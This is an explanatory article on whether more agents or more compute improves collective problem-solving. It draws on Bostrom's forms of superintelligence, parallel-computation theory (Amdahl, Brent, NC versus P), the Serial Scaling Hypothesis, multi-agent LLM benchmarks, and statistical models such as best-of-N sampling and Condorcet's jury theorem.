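# More agents or more compute: how collective cognition scales and which kinds of thinking run in parallel

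## The question and its terms

Collective cognition is several minds working on one problem, as in a research group, a company, a jury, or a set of AI programs that pass messages to each other. The question of how it scales covers how much better such a group performs as it grows, and whether the same resources would achieve more if they were used to make one mind faster, give it longer to think, or build a better one. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists have all studied parts of this question. AI has made it a spending decision, because the owner of a stock of chips can use them for any of these purposes.

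The basic unit is the agent, one human or artificial mind that pursues a task with its own memory and sequence of steps.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and distinguished three forms.

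- **Speed superintelligence** can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
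- **Quality superintelligence** is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The gap Bostrom had in mind is at least as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants.

Bostrom's example of collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Increasing Earth's population by half would not be enough to qualify.

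Bostrom thought each form suited different work, though he hedged a good deal ("there may be no definite ordering"). Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order. Collectives do best when a problem breaks into parts that can be solved in parallel and checked independently, as when engineers design separate components of a space shuttle or staff run separate branches of a hamburger chain. They do worst when the parts all depend on each other and nobody can check one on its own. Bostrom suspected that an office building full of hacks would not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. The introductory site AISafety.info adds that no number of people will ever write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to find general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

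These judgements are drawn from experience with organisations. They are plausible, but nobody can test whether ten thousand average physicists would have arrived at general relativity in 1915, and Bostrom did not estimate how much of one form it would take to match another.

### What ten times the compute buys

A buyer needs to know how much of one resource can replace a given amount of another. Suppose a laboratory has one AI agent working on a problem, and the laboratory's computing power grows tenfold. The laboratory has four options for using the increase.

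| Purchase | What grows tenfold | Time on the clock | Nearest of Bostrom's forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents | Lines of thought running at once | Shorter only if the task splits | Collective |
| Longer running | Steps in one line of thought | About ten times as long | None (patience stands in for speed) |
| A larger model | Computation behind each step | The same or longer | Quality, if size brings it |
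| Faster agents | Steps per second | About a tenth | Speed |

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, an adjustable number used in the calculation. A model with ten times the active parameters therefore needs ten times the computation per token, not counting the computation used to train it.

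Serial speed is the number of dependent steps that a single line of thought completes per unit of time. Unlike the other quantities, it can be increased with money only up to a point. Spreading one model over more chips raises it somewhat, until communication between the chips cancels the gain. A laboratory can order ten times as many chips next year, but not chips that are ten times as fast. Trammell (2026) makes the same point about AI experiments in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so extra compute allows more runs side by side, but shortening any one run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

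To compare the four purchases one needs the marginal return on each: the extra performance gained from a small proportional increase in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If $P$ is performance and $x$ is the input (the number of agents, say, or the length of the run), the marginal return is

$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial \ln x}.$$

A value of 1 means that one per cent more input gives one per cent more performance. A value of 0.3, if it held steady, would mean that doubling the input multiplies performance by about 1.23. A value of zero means that extra input adds nothing, and a negative value means that it lowers performance. The value also depends on the choice of $P$. Problems solved per day can grow without limit, but the percentage of correct answers stops at 100, so returns measured in percentages must shrink near the top.

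### One fact and a thousand documents

The marginal returns to thinking vary by task. In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) proposed imagining separate curves for each task, showing how performance rises with speed, numbers or quality. Her example was finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people would be only a bit quicker than one, depending on how much they differ and whether they find a clever way to complement each other.

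Suppose a search takes an ordinary searcher between eight and twelve minutes, with every duration in that range equally likely. One ordinary searcher needs ten minutes on average, and the fast searcher needs one. Ten ordinary searchers who start together and stop when the first one succeeds need about eight minutes and twenty seconds on average. They would gain more if luck made search times vary more.

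If the same people have a thousand documents to check, at six minutes each, one ordinary person needs a hundred hours and a person who works ten times as fast needs ten. Ten ordinary people are almost as quick as the fast person on this task, because they need ten hours plus some time to hand out the documents and collect the results.

Computer scientists describe the difference with two quantities. The work of a computation is the total number of elementary steps it needs. Its serial depth is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. The document pile holds a hundred hours of work, but its depth is about six minutes, because no document has to wait for another. The search for a fact is mostly depth, since the searcher reads one page to learn what to type next. If $W$ is the work and $D$ the depth, both expressed as the time one agent would take, then $p$ agents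 need at least

$$T_p \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{p},\, D\right).$$

Speed-up is the time a task takes on one agent divided by the time it takes on many, and by this formula it cannot exceed $W/D$. In the documents example, the limit is 1,000. If eight of the ten minutes of a search lie on a single chain, the limit is 1.25, however many people search. Real groups fall below the limit because of coordination cost, which is the time, compute or quality lost to dividing work, communicating and combining results.

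A task's depth depends on the methods people currently have for doing it. Trammell asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it, and repeat. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, which would shorten the chain of steps in a way that adding engineers could not.

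A decomposable task is one that splits into parts which separate agents can do with little exchange of information. The pile of documents is decomposable, but a short story in which every scene depends on the last is much less so. Bostrom's description of what suits collectives also included the condition that people can check the parts independently. This calls for a verifier, which is a procedure that can score a proposed answer reliably without knowing the right one in advance. A lock is a verifier for keys, so ten people with ten bunches of keys get through a door sooner than one person does, even though nobody has divided the problem into smaller ones. If ten people each write an ending for the story, they have no such test to settle which is best.

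AI developers have run into Grace's contrast in practice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool whose instructions assign one agent to simple fact-finding and more than ten to complex research. Anthropic added these rules because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents (agents directed by a lead agent) for a simple query. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a team of agents found the answers by dividing up the work, while a single agent searched for one item after another and failed.

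Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the *WideSearch* benchmark entirely from such jobs, which they call "more repetitive than cognitively complex". Agents collect many separate facts, each of which can be checked independently, and organize them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, used the benchmark to trace two of Grace's curves for a small language model. Giving one agent more turns helped only at first, as the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. Adding subagents also helped, but the score fell when there were ten, probably because the lead agent could not reconcile conflicting reports. After the model was trained to work in a team, the score kept rising up to ten subagents. The tasks were the same throughout, so the marginal return on the tenth subagent went from negative to positive because the team worked together better. The structure of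 a task limits how well agents can do, but how close they get to that limit depends on the agents themselves.

Grace concluded from the comparison that a speed intelligence should do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything the collective can do. Adding minds requires a task that can be split, takes more communication, and can't finish any single piece sooner. Parallel computation theory has a proof of a similar claim for machines, since one fast processor can do the steps of many slow ones in turn. Grace offered one exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but partly withdrew it because a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. The argument seems right, but it compares ten minds with one that is ten times as fast, which nobody can simply buy.

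### Equal budget and equal deadline

People who disagree about whether teams beat single agents are often making different comparisons. Some give both sides the same total budget, in computation or money, and as much time as they need. Others give both sides the same deadline but let them use different amounts of hardware. In the example of the thousand documents, ten agents have no advantage over one on an equal budget, because the reading uses the same budget however many agents do it. With a deadline of ten hours, the ten agents finish, while the single agent reads only a hundred documents.

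In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) ran the equal-budget comparison on questions that require chaining several facts together. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons, and either gave them all to one agent or divided them among a team. With 500 tokens, one agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct across four models and two sets of questions, while the best of five team designs, a debate, averaged 38.0. Teams came out clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning by anyone. The budget did not include prompts, so teams could repeatedly read the question and their members' messages without using any of it, which if anything favoured them.

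Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a looser comparison, in which a team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research questions. By Anthropic's own account, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about fifteen times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic itself says that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. It also reports that running subagents and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex queries, compared with early agents that searched sequentially. Both results are consistent with Tran and Kiela's. A team may well suit a buyer with a deadline, even though a buyer with a fixed budget should choose a single agent.

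Parallel work does not always save time either. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), a team of agents that explained medical results cost 2.02 times as much per query as a single agent and kept the user waiting 1.31 times as long (19.2 seconds rather than 14.7). The team made 1.70 times as many calls to the model, so running some of them at once did reduce the delay.

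The term "speed-up" can also be misleading. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by dividing the time a team's run would have taken if its work had been done one piece after another by the time the run took. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratio with a moderate number of subagents running at once, although Kimi K2.5 kept the most busy. Because the ratio compares a team only with a sequential version of itself, a team that does a lot of needless work in parallel can score well and still finish later than one competent agent.

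### Parallelism inside a mind and between minds

A single agent already computes in parallel. Billions of neurons are active together in a brain, and a language model carries out vast numbers of multiplications at once to produce each token, although it produces the tokens one at a time. All of that activity serves one line of thought with one memory. Separate agents have separate memories and can share what they learn only by sending messages.

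Tran and Kiela put the cost of this into a short argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team's members write on the basis of $C$. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

An ideal reader of $C$ therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of $M$. The theorem is sound, but two of its assumptions often fail. The first is that the reader is ideal. Real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team may outperform a single agent once this gets bad enough. The second is that the messages come from $C$ alone, but subagents that read a hundred web pages bring back facts that the single agent never had.

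The difference between one mind and many is a matter of degree. Bostrom thought that the people of MegaEarth, if they kept improving their communications, might eventually merge into a single intellect and become a quality superintelligence. AI agents start closer to that point than people do. Trammell notes that new copies can begin with identical weights (the numbers set by training) and identical contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of schooling. But copies also share their biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

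### Counting heads in forecasts

Forecasts of a world with millions of copied AI workers depend on all this, but they often count only the workers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided the tokens the company's models produce in a day by the tokens needed to match a day of human work, and acknowledged in a footnote that the estimate leaves aside how fast the systems run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives number and speed separately: about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on 6 per cent of a leading company's compute. Together they would do as much thinking per day as 50 million workers at human speed, but each copy would get through fifty days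 of consecutive thought in a day. The two workforces would process a pile of documents about equally fast, but on a problem with a long chain of dependent steps, the million fast copies could finish in a week what would take the 50 million most of a year. Trammell adds that a million AI researchers are useful only insofar as they can avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work, so whether automated research would set off explosive growth depends partly on how quickly that ability improves. Trammell calls its value an important empirical question that "has barely been studied".

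## What the theory of parallel computation shows

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the question, with processors in place of minds. Their theory leaves out misunderstandings and disputes over who does what, and most of it also ignores communication overhead. Its results are therefore close to a best case for teams.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against the "prophets" who thought that the single computer had reached its limits. About 40 per cent of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and apparently had to run in order. Amdahl thought that a specialised system might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The remaining housekeeping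 would then limit the speedup from parallel hardware to at most five to seven times.

The paper contains no formula, but the one that now carries Amdahl's name takes only a line or two to derive. Let a job take one unit of time on one processor, and let $s$ be the share of that time that goes on steps which must run in order. On $N$ processors the serial part still takes $s$, while the rest shrinks to $(1-s)/N$. The speed-up is

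$$S(N) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}.$$

With a serial share of 5 per cent, 16 processors give a speed-up of 9.1 and 1,000 processors give 19.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 with any number of processors, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. Increasing the number of processors by 1 per cent raises the speed-up by 0.95 per cent starting from one processor, by about 0.54 per cent at 16, and by less than 0.02 per cent at 1,000. With 1,000 processors, reducing the serial share would help far more, since cutting it from 5 to 4 per cent would raise the speed-up to 24.4.

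Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied from Sandia National Laboratories, where three programs with serial shares below 1 per cent had achieved speed-ups of over 1,000 on 1,024 processors. Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger machine rarely run the old problem on it. They refine the grid of a simulation or add detail until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Suppose that the serial part stays the same size while the parallel part grows with the machine, and let $s'$ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. One processor would need $s' + (1-s')N$ units of time for the same job, so the scaled speed-up is

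$$S'(N) = s' + (1-s')N.$$

With a share of 5 per cent and 1,000 processors this comes to about 950.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical. Their results look contradictory because Amdahl measured the serial part as a share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson measured it as a share of the running time on many. In the example, the enlarged job would take one processor 950 units of time. The serial part takes 0.05 units, or about 0.005 per cent of that time. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

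So the dispute is about what the buyer wants. A weather service can always use a finer grid, but someone who wants a particular theorem proved has no larger version of it to prove. Enlarging a simulation can also lengthen its serial part. In many methods, halving the distance between grid points requires halving the time step too. A three-dimensional simulation then has eight times as many points and twice as many steps, so it takes twice as long even with eight times as many processors.

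### How many processors a job can use

Few jobs divide neatly into a serial part and a parallel part. In most of them each step depends on some of the others. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), gave a bound that covers this general case. Suppose that a computation has $W$ steps in all and would take $D$ rounds with unlimited processors, with $w_i$ steps in round $i$. With only $p$ processors, go through the same rounds in order. Round $i$ now takes $w_i/p$ units of time, rounded up, which is at most $(w_i + p - 1)/p$. Adding up the $D$ rounds gives

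$$T_p \le D + \frac{W-D}{p} \le \frac{W}{p} + D.$$

The time also cannot be less than the larger of $W/p$ and $D$, so the bound is never more than twice the best possible time. Blelloch (2009) states the bound for any "greedy" schedule, one that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run, so achieving it doesn't require a clever plan. Amdahl's formula is the same expression, with $D/W$ as the serial share.

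If a job has 1,000 hours of work ($W$) and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 10 hours ($D$), ten workers need between 100 and 109 hours, a hundred need between 10 and 20, and a thousand need between 10 and 11. Speed rises almost in proportion to the number of workers until that number gets near $W/D$, which is 100 here. Well above that, extra workers save hardly any time. Brent ignored the time for fetching data and communicating, so in real teams extra workers tend to stop helping much at a smaller team size.

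### Why speed can imitate numbers

One processor that is $p$ times as fast can do anything that $p$ slower processors can in the same time or less. In each round, the slow processors complete at most $p$ steps in total, and the fast one can do those steps one after another in the same amount of time. It needs enough memory to hold everything the slow ones held. The slow processors can't always match the fast one, because when each step depends on the one before, $p$ of them are no faster than one, and the fast processor takes $1/p$ of the time.

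Brent's bound shows how much this matters for a given task. The fast processor takes $W/p$, so the slow team takes at most $1 + pD/W$ times as long. For ten people who read a thousand documents, $pD/W$ is 0.01, so the team takes at most 1 per cent longer than one person who reads ten times as fast. For the search in which eight of the ten minutes lie on one chain, $pD/W$ is 8, and a searcher who works ten times as fast takes at most an eighth as long as ten ordinary ones.

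None of this takes account of price. Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that price also favoured one faster machine over more processors. Statistics suggested that a single machine with twice the hardware would perform four times as well, while two processors with a shared memory took 2.2 times the hardware and performed only 1.8 times as well. Buyers of AI chips today can't get four times the performance from twice the hardware.

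The proof also gives a way to test Katja Grace's possible exception, that groups bring a diversity of knowledge and approaches. Suppose ten slow machines attack a problem with ten different programs. A fast machine can repeatedly run one step of each program in turn, and it will have the answer as soon as the first of the slow machines would. The proof therefore still holds when the programs differ, provided that the fast machine stores all ten and keeps their data separate.

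A person can't do that, however fast they think. If Einstein had thought ten times faster, he could have learned a twenty-year field in two years, but he would have brought the same habits of mind to it, and ideas from his first approach would have leaked into the second. Grace's exception therefore seems right for a single mind that has merely been sped up, but wrong for fast hardware, which can run several different minds in turn. A laboratory with faster chips could run several different models on them and lose little diversity, though it would still need to have those models.

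### NC, P and the circuit value problem

Someone may find a method that solves the same problem in fewer sequential steps, so complexity theorists ask how fast the best possible method could be and how its running time grows with the input size, $n$.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of $n$. The class NC, short for "Nick's Class" after the theorist Nick Pippenger, contains those that many processors can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of $\log n$, with the number of processors bounded by a fixed power of $n$. Logarithms grow so slowly that the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and the square of that is about 400. Processors can share memory under several rules, but *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) explains that switching between the usual ones changes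 the time and the number of processors too little to affect which problems belong to NC.

Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, illustrate the idea with sorting a list of $n$ items. The obvious method is to have each processor sort part of the list and then merge the parts in pairs. The last merge runs through the whole list on a single processor, so more than about $\log n$ processors help little. Another method assigns a processor to every pair of items. All the comparisons happen at once, and an item's place in the order is the number of items it exceeds. Adding up the results in a tree takes about $\log n$ rounds. Sorting a million items this way would take a trillion processors, so the theory's standard of feasibility is generous, but the example shows how much time a change of method can save.

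Everything in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that "we know of no provably inherently sequential problem", and *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) still states only that NC is contained in P.

Theorists can show that some problems are at least as hard to parallelise as any other in P. A problem in P is P-complete if fast parallel procedures can translate every problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. The best-known case is the circuit value problem, which Richard Ladner proved P-complete in 1975. The input is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates and the zeros and ones that enter it, and the task is to find the last gate's output. One processor can work through the gates in order, taking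 about a million steps for a million gates.

The problem is complete because circuits can reproduce any computation. A run of $T$ steps on a simple computer unrolls into a circuit of roughly $T^2$ gates, with one layer per step. The layers are all alike, so many processors can build the circuit quickly. A fast parallel method for evaluating every deep circuit would therefore also give the output of any polynomial-time program quickly. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

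The work of checking the same circuit is easy to divide. Given a list of what every gate outputs, a million checkers can simultaneously compare one gate each with its inputs. If none of them finds a mistake, the answer is right. Guessing the list instead of computing it is hopeless, since a million gates have $2^{1,000,000}$ possible lists. A large group can therefore quickly verify a long argument that took one mind a long time to produce, as long as the author writes down every step.

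### Chains that turn out to be short

Unlike the circuit, some problems that people solve one step at a time have a known fast parallel method. Running totals are an example. To turn the list 3, 1, 4, 1 into 3, 4, 8, 9, a person adds each number to the previous total. In the parallel method, every position adds the number one place to its left at the same time, which gives 3, 4, 5, 5. Every position then adds the number two places to its left, which gives 3, 4, 8, 9. The distance doubles in each round, so a million totals take 20 rounds.

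Brent proved something more surprising about arithmetic. Take an expression in which each quantity appears once, with any number of brackets nested inside each other. It looks as though the innermost bracket must come first. Brent's method picks out an inner part of about half the size, calls its unknown value $x$, and starts on the outer part without waiting for it. Whatever the outer part looks like, it equals

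$$\frac{Ax+B}{Cx+D}$$

for four quantities $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ that do not depend on $x$. One group of processors finds these while another finds $x$, and a few more operations put the results together. Each group can divide its own part in a similar way. An expression with a million quantities needs at most about 90 steps on a million processors, where a single processor would need 999,999. The price is up to ten times as many operations in total.

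The trick works because everything the second group needs to know about the missing result fits into a short formula. Similarly, one colleague can plan for each possible outcome of an experiment that another is still running, which is manageable with two or three outcomes. In a general circuit, however, one layer may pass thousands of bits to the next and later gates reuse earlier results, so a plan for every possible case would be exponentially long.

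The determinant, a number that shows among other things whether a system of linear equations has a unique solution, is another case. Students compute it by clearing a table of numbers one column at a time, and clearing each column changes the rest of the table. With the usual rule for choosing which row to use next, predicting the exact steps of this procedure is P-complete. Yet the determinant is in NC, because other methods compute powers of the table in parallel and combine them, in time that grows like $\log^2 n$. Greenlaw and colleagues warn that a particular procedure can be hard to run in parallel even when the answer can be computed quickly in parallel another way.

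In other cases nobody has found a shortcut, despite good reasons to look. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large modulus, and repeating the process with that remainder. Cryptographers use this to build puzzles that should take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers the solver has. Several processors can share the arithmetic within one squaring, but the next squaring can't start until they have the result.

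Their confidence depends on the factors of the modulus being secret, though. For example, repeatedly squaring 5 with the modulus 77 gives 25, 9, 4 and 16, and then 25 again, so the millionth result is the same as the fourth, which is 16. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 times 11 can work out such a cycle in advance. Cryptographers believe that when the modulus has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, there is no quicker way than to do the squarings. They have no proof of this, and nobody has shown the problem to be P-complete.

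### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

AI researchers usually report computing power as a single number, as if width and depth could replace each other. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues object to this in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026). They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size, with depth bounded by a power of $\log n$, can solve it, and inherently serial otherwise. They call this class of parallel problems TC, which is the same as NC. They hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning are inherently serial, so that progress on them requires more serial computation and not just more parallel computation.

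Their examples are cellular automata, moving bodies that push or hit each other, sequences of decisions, and mathematical questions. The support is clearest for cellular automata. In one called Rule 110, each cell in a row becomes 0 or 1 according to eight rules based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general way to skip ahead in it would also be a way to skip ahead in any other computation. Idealised billiard balls can also act as a computer.

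The case that mathematics is inherently serial is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that solving a school word problem resembles evaluating a circuit, because each quantity depends on earlier ones. But Brent's expressions also fit that description, and they parallelise if each quantity appears only once. School problems are also short, whereas the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a problem with a long line of dependent steps is probably inherently serial, but the running totals are a counterexample. The paper also cites tests in which longer reasoning beat voting among shorter attempts. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show what the best possible method could do.

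The argument about current AI models is more solid. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers, each of which processes all the tokens of a text at once. One pass through a 96-layer transformer takes 96 serial steps, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues build on showed that, in one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and polynomial width can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority votes.

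That is a much tighter limit than NC. An example is the problem of working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. With $n$ shuffles, combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about $\log n$ rounds. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) lists this among the hardest problems in NC¹, the level of NC with depth proportional to $\log n$. Theorists believe that a constant number of layers is not enough to solve it. If so, a transformer that has to answer at once would fail on long lists of shuffles, even though the problem parallelises very well. Any particular model can still handle lists up to some length, and a model with more layers can handle longer ones.

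Step-by-step reasoning changes this because the model reads back what it has written. Every new token takes another pass, so the number of passes can grow with the problem. In Liu and colleagues' example, a 96-layer model reads a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 serial steps but needs 3,145,728 to write it. In theory, a fixed transformer that can write a polynomial number of tokens can solve every problem in P. This result shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues say they tried to extend the theory to training and failed.

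If a thousand copies of an AI model each answer in one pass and a majority vote decides the result, together they amount to a wider circuit with one more layer. The vote may well remove random errors, but the group stays inside TC⁰, as each copy does. Agents that read and reply to each other's messages gain depth with every round, but each round takes more time.

Liu and colleagues also prove a new result about diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps until an image or an answer appears. If every step uses a TC⁰ network and the model can solve a problem reliably with unlimited steps, then the problem is in TC⁰, even though each step starts from the result of the last. This is because the process converges quickly. Leaving logarithmic factors aside, the error from using only $T$ steps is at most proportional to $d/T$, where $d$ is the number of independent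 directions in which correct outputs can vary. If $d$ does not grow with the problem, some fixed number of steps is accurate enough, and a fixed number of constant-depth steps still has constant depth. Running copies with different random noise and taking a majority vote removes the remaining uncertainty.

Experimental results seem consistent with the theorem. In the studies that Liu and colleagues cite, image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps, and a language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the theorem requires a well-trained model and an output whose $d$ stays fixed, so it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out longer reasoning for harder problems.

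### What an inherently serial problem still allows

All of these negative results assume that NC and P differ. Liu and colleagues write at one point that current models are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, but they acknowledge in their appendix that the assumption is unproven and that their distinction would not hold without it. The assumption is reasonable, and much of the field would have to be wrong for it to be false.

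The label "inherently serial" means only that parallel computing cannot bring the time down to a power of $\log n$, which still leaves room for very large speed-ups. The obvious method for finding one cell of Rule 110 after a million rows updates about a trillion cells in a million rounds. $W/D$ is therefore a million, so hundreds of thousands of processors could all be useful. That ratio is more informative than the problem's complexity class for deciding how many agents to buy.

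The results also concern worst cases. A problem can be P-complete even if only some of its inputs are hard to parallelise, and those may not be the inputs people care about. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints. It is P-complete in general, but a restricted version has a highly parallel solution.

Some problems that are P-complete to solve exactly can be approximated in NC, and the boundary can be sharp. In a network of acquaintances, the $k$-core is the group that remains after repeatedly removing everyone who has fewer than $k$ acquaintances left in the network, until nobody else has to leave. *Sub-polynomial parameterized complexity of k-core* (2026) recounts Anderson and Mayr's result that this problem is P-complete, and so is approximating it within any factor smaller than two. For any factor larger than two,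 there is a method in NC.

Other problems are hard even to approximate in parallel. Liu and colleagues built a game in which the player chooses between two circuits and scores by finding a deep gate that outputs a 1. Unless NC equals P, every parallel rule for choosing moves will earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best score in some versions of the game. They designed the game to be hard, so it doesn't show that ordinary decisions are equally hard.

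For problems outside P, the amount of work is often a bigger obstacle than the depth. If the only known way to solve a puzzle is to try an exponential number of candidates, for example, many processors can try candidates at once. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to problems of more moderate difficulty.

Serial work can also be done before the question arrives. A long training run may find a good way of making decisions, which engineers can then compress into a network that answers quickly. Grace made a similar point about companies in *Superintelligence 5*. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, the company reacts no faster than the employee standing there. The rest of the company contributes its intelligence through procedures it developed earlier, perhaps over months or years.

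## Statistical models of many agents on one problem

The theory of parallel computation assumes that every processor does its step correctly, but agents often fail. People often put several agents on one problem because one may succeed where another does not. A few simple formulas describe how much this helps. They give widely different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether anyone can recognise a right answer, how often agents make the same mistake, and how much they must communicate.

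### When one success is enough

Suppose that each agent solves a problem with probability $p$, that the attempts are independent, and that a verifier can tell which ones succeeded. The group fails only if every attempt fails, so its chance of success is

$$P_N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.6 per cent with ten attempts, 63 per cent with a hundred, and almost 100 per cent with a thousand. The marginal return starts near 1, since doubling a small number of attempts almost doubles the chance, and then falls towards zero. As with the pile of documents, a team finishes sooner than a single agent but doesn't save money.

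Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used the formula to question a well-known result about teamwork. Some twenty years earlier, Shaw had given three puzzles, such as getting three jealous husbands and their wives across a river, to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did much better, and Shaw attributed this to the way their members worked together. Lorge and Solomon asked how often a group would succeed simply because it happened to include somebody who could solve the puzzle alone. Three of the 21 individuals solved the first puzzle, so the formula predicts that 46 per cent of groups would solve it, and three of the five did. For the third puzzle it predicts 33 per cent, and two of the five groups succeeded. Chance could easily explain both differences, but five groups are too few for a strong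 test. The formula did not fit the results for the second puzzle, which three groups and no individuals solved.

Lorge and Solomon's other model splits a puzzle into two stages. Suppose that 15 per cent of people can do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, and 15 per cent only the second. Then 61 per cent of groups of four have somebody for each stage, but only 48 per cent include someone who can do both. Lorge and Solomon picked these percentages to match Shaw's results, so the match is no evidence for the model. The model also assumes that the group recognises a correct first stage when somebody proposes one.

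The formula overestimates the share of problems solved when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is still 1 per cent, but a hundred attempts at each problem solve 43 per cent of the problems instead of 63 per cent, and no number of attempts solves more than half.

On many tasks, answers vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts beats the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2. Better agents can therefore replace many extra ones. Ten agents whose mean score is one standard deviation higher do as well as 100 of the original agents, and ten whose mean is two standard deviations higher do as well as about 3,000.

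This best-of-N rule also needs a good verifier. If the verifier's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain is $r$ times the gain with a perfect verifier. With $r = 0.5$, a thousand attempts gain about 1.6 standard deviations, hardly more than ten attempts with a perfect verifier.

### Votes without a verifier

When nobody can check the answers, the group can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers an odd number of voters who choose independently between two answers, each with probability $p$ of being right. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty if $p$ is above one half and falls toward zero if $p$ is below one half.

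| Voters | Every question at p = 0.6 | Every question at p = 0.4 | Half at p = 0.9, half at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

The last column is the most realistic. Although a single voter is right on 65 per cent of those questions, three voters do only slightly better and 101 do much worse, because voting raises accuracy on questions that a single voter usually gets right and lowers it on those a single voter usually gets wrong. *The more the merrier?*, a study of people whose answers were pooled without discussion, likewise found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate.

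Voting also takes many more attempts than verification to reach similar accuracy. At $p = 0.6$, five attempts with a verifier succeed 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than 101 votes do.
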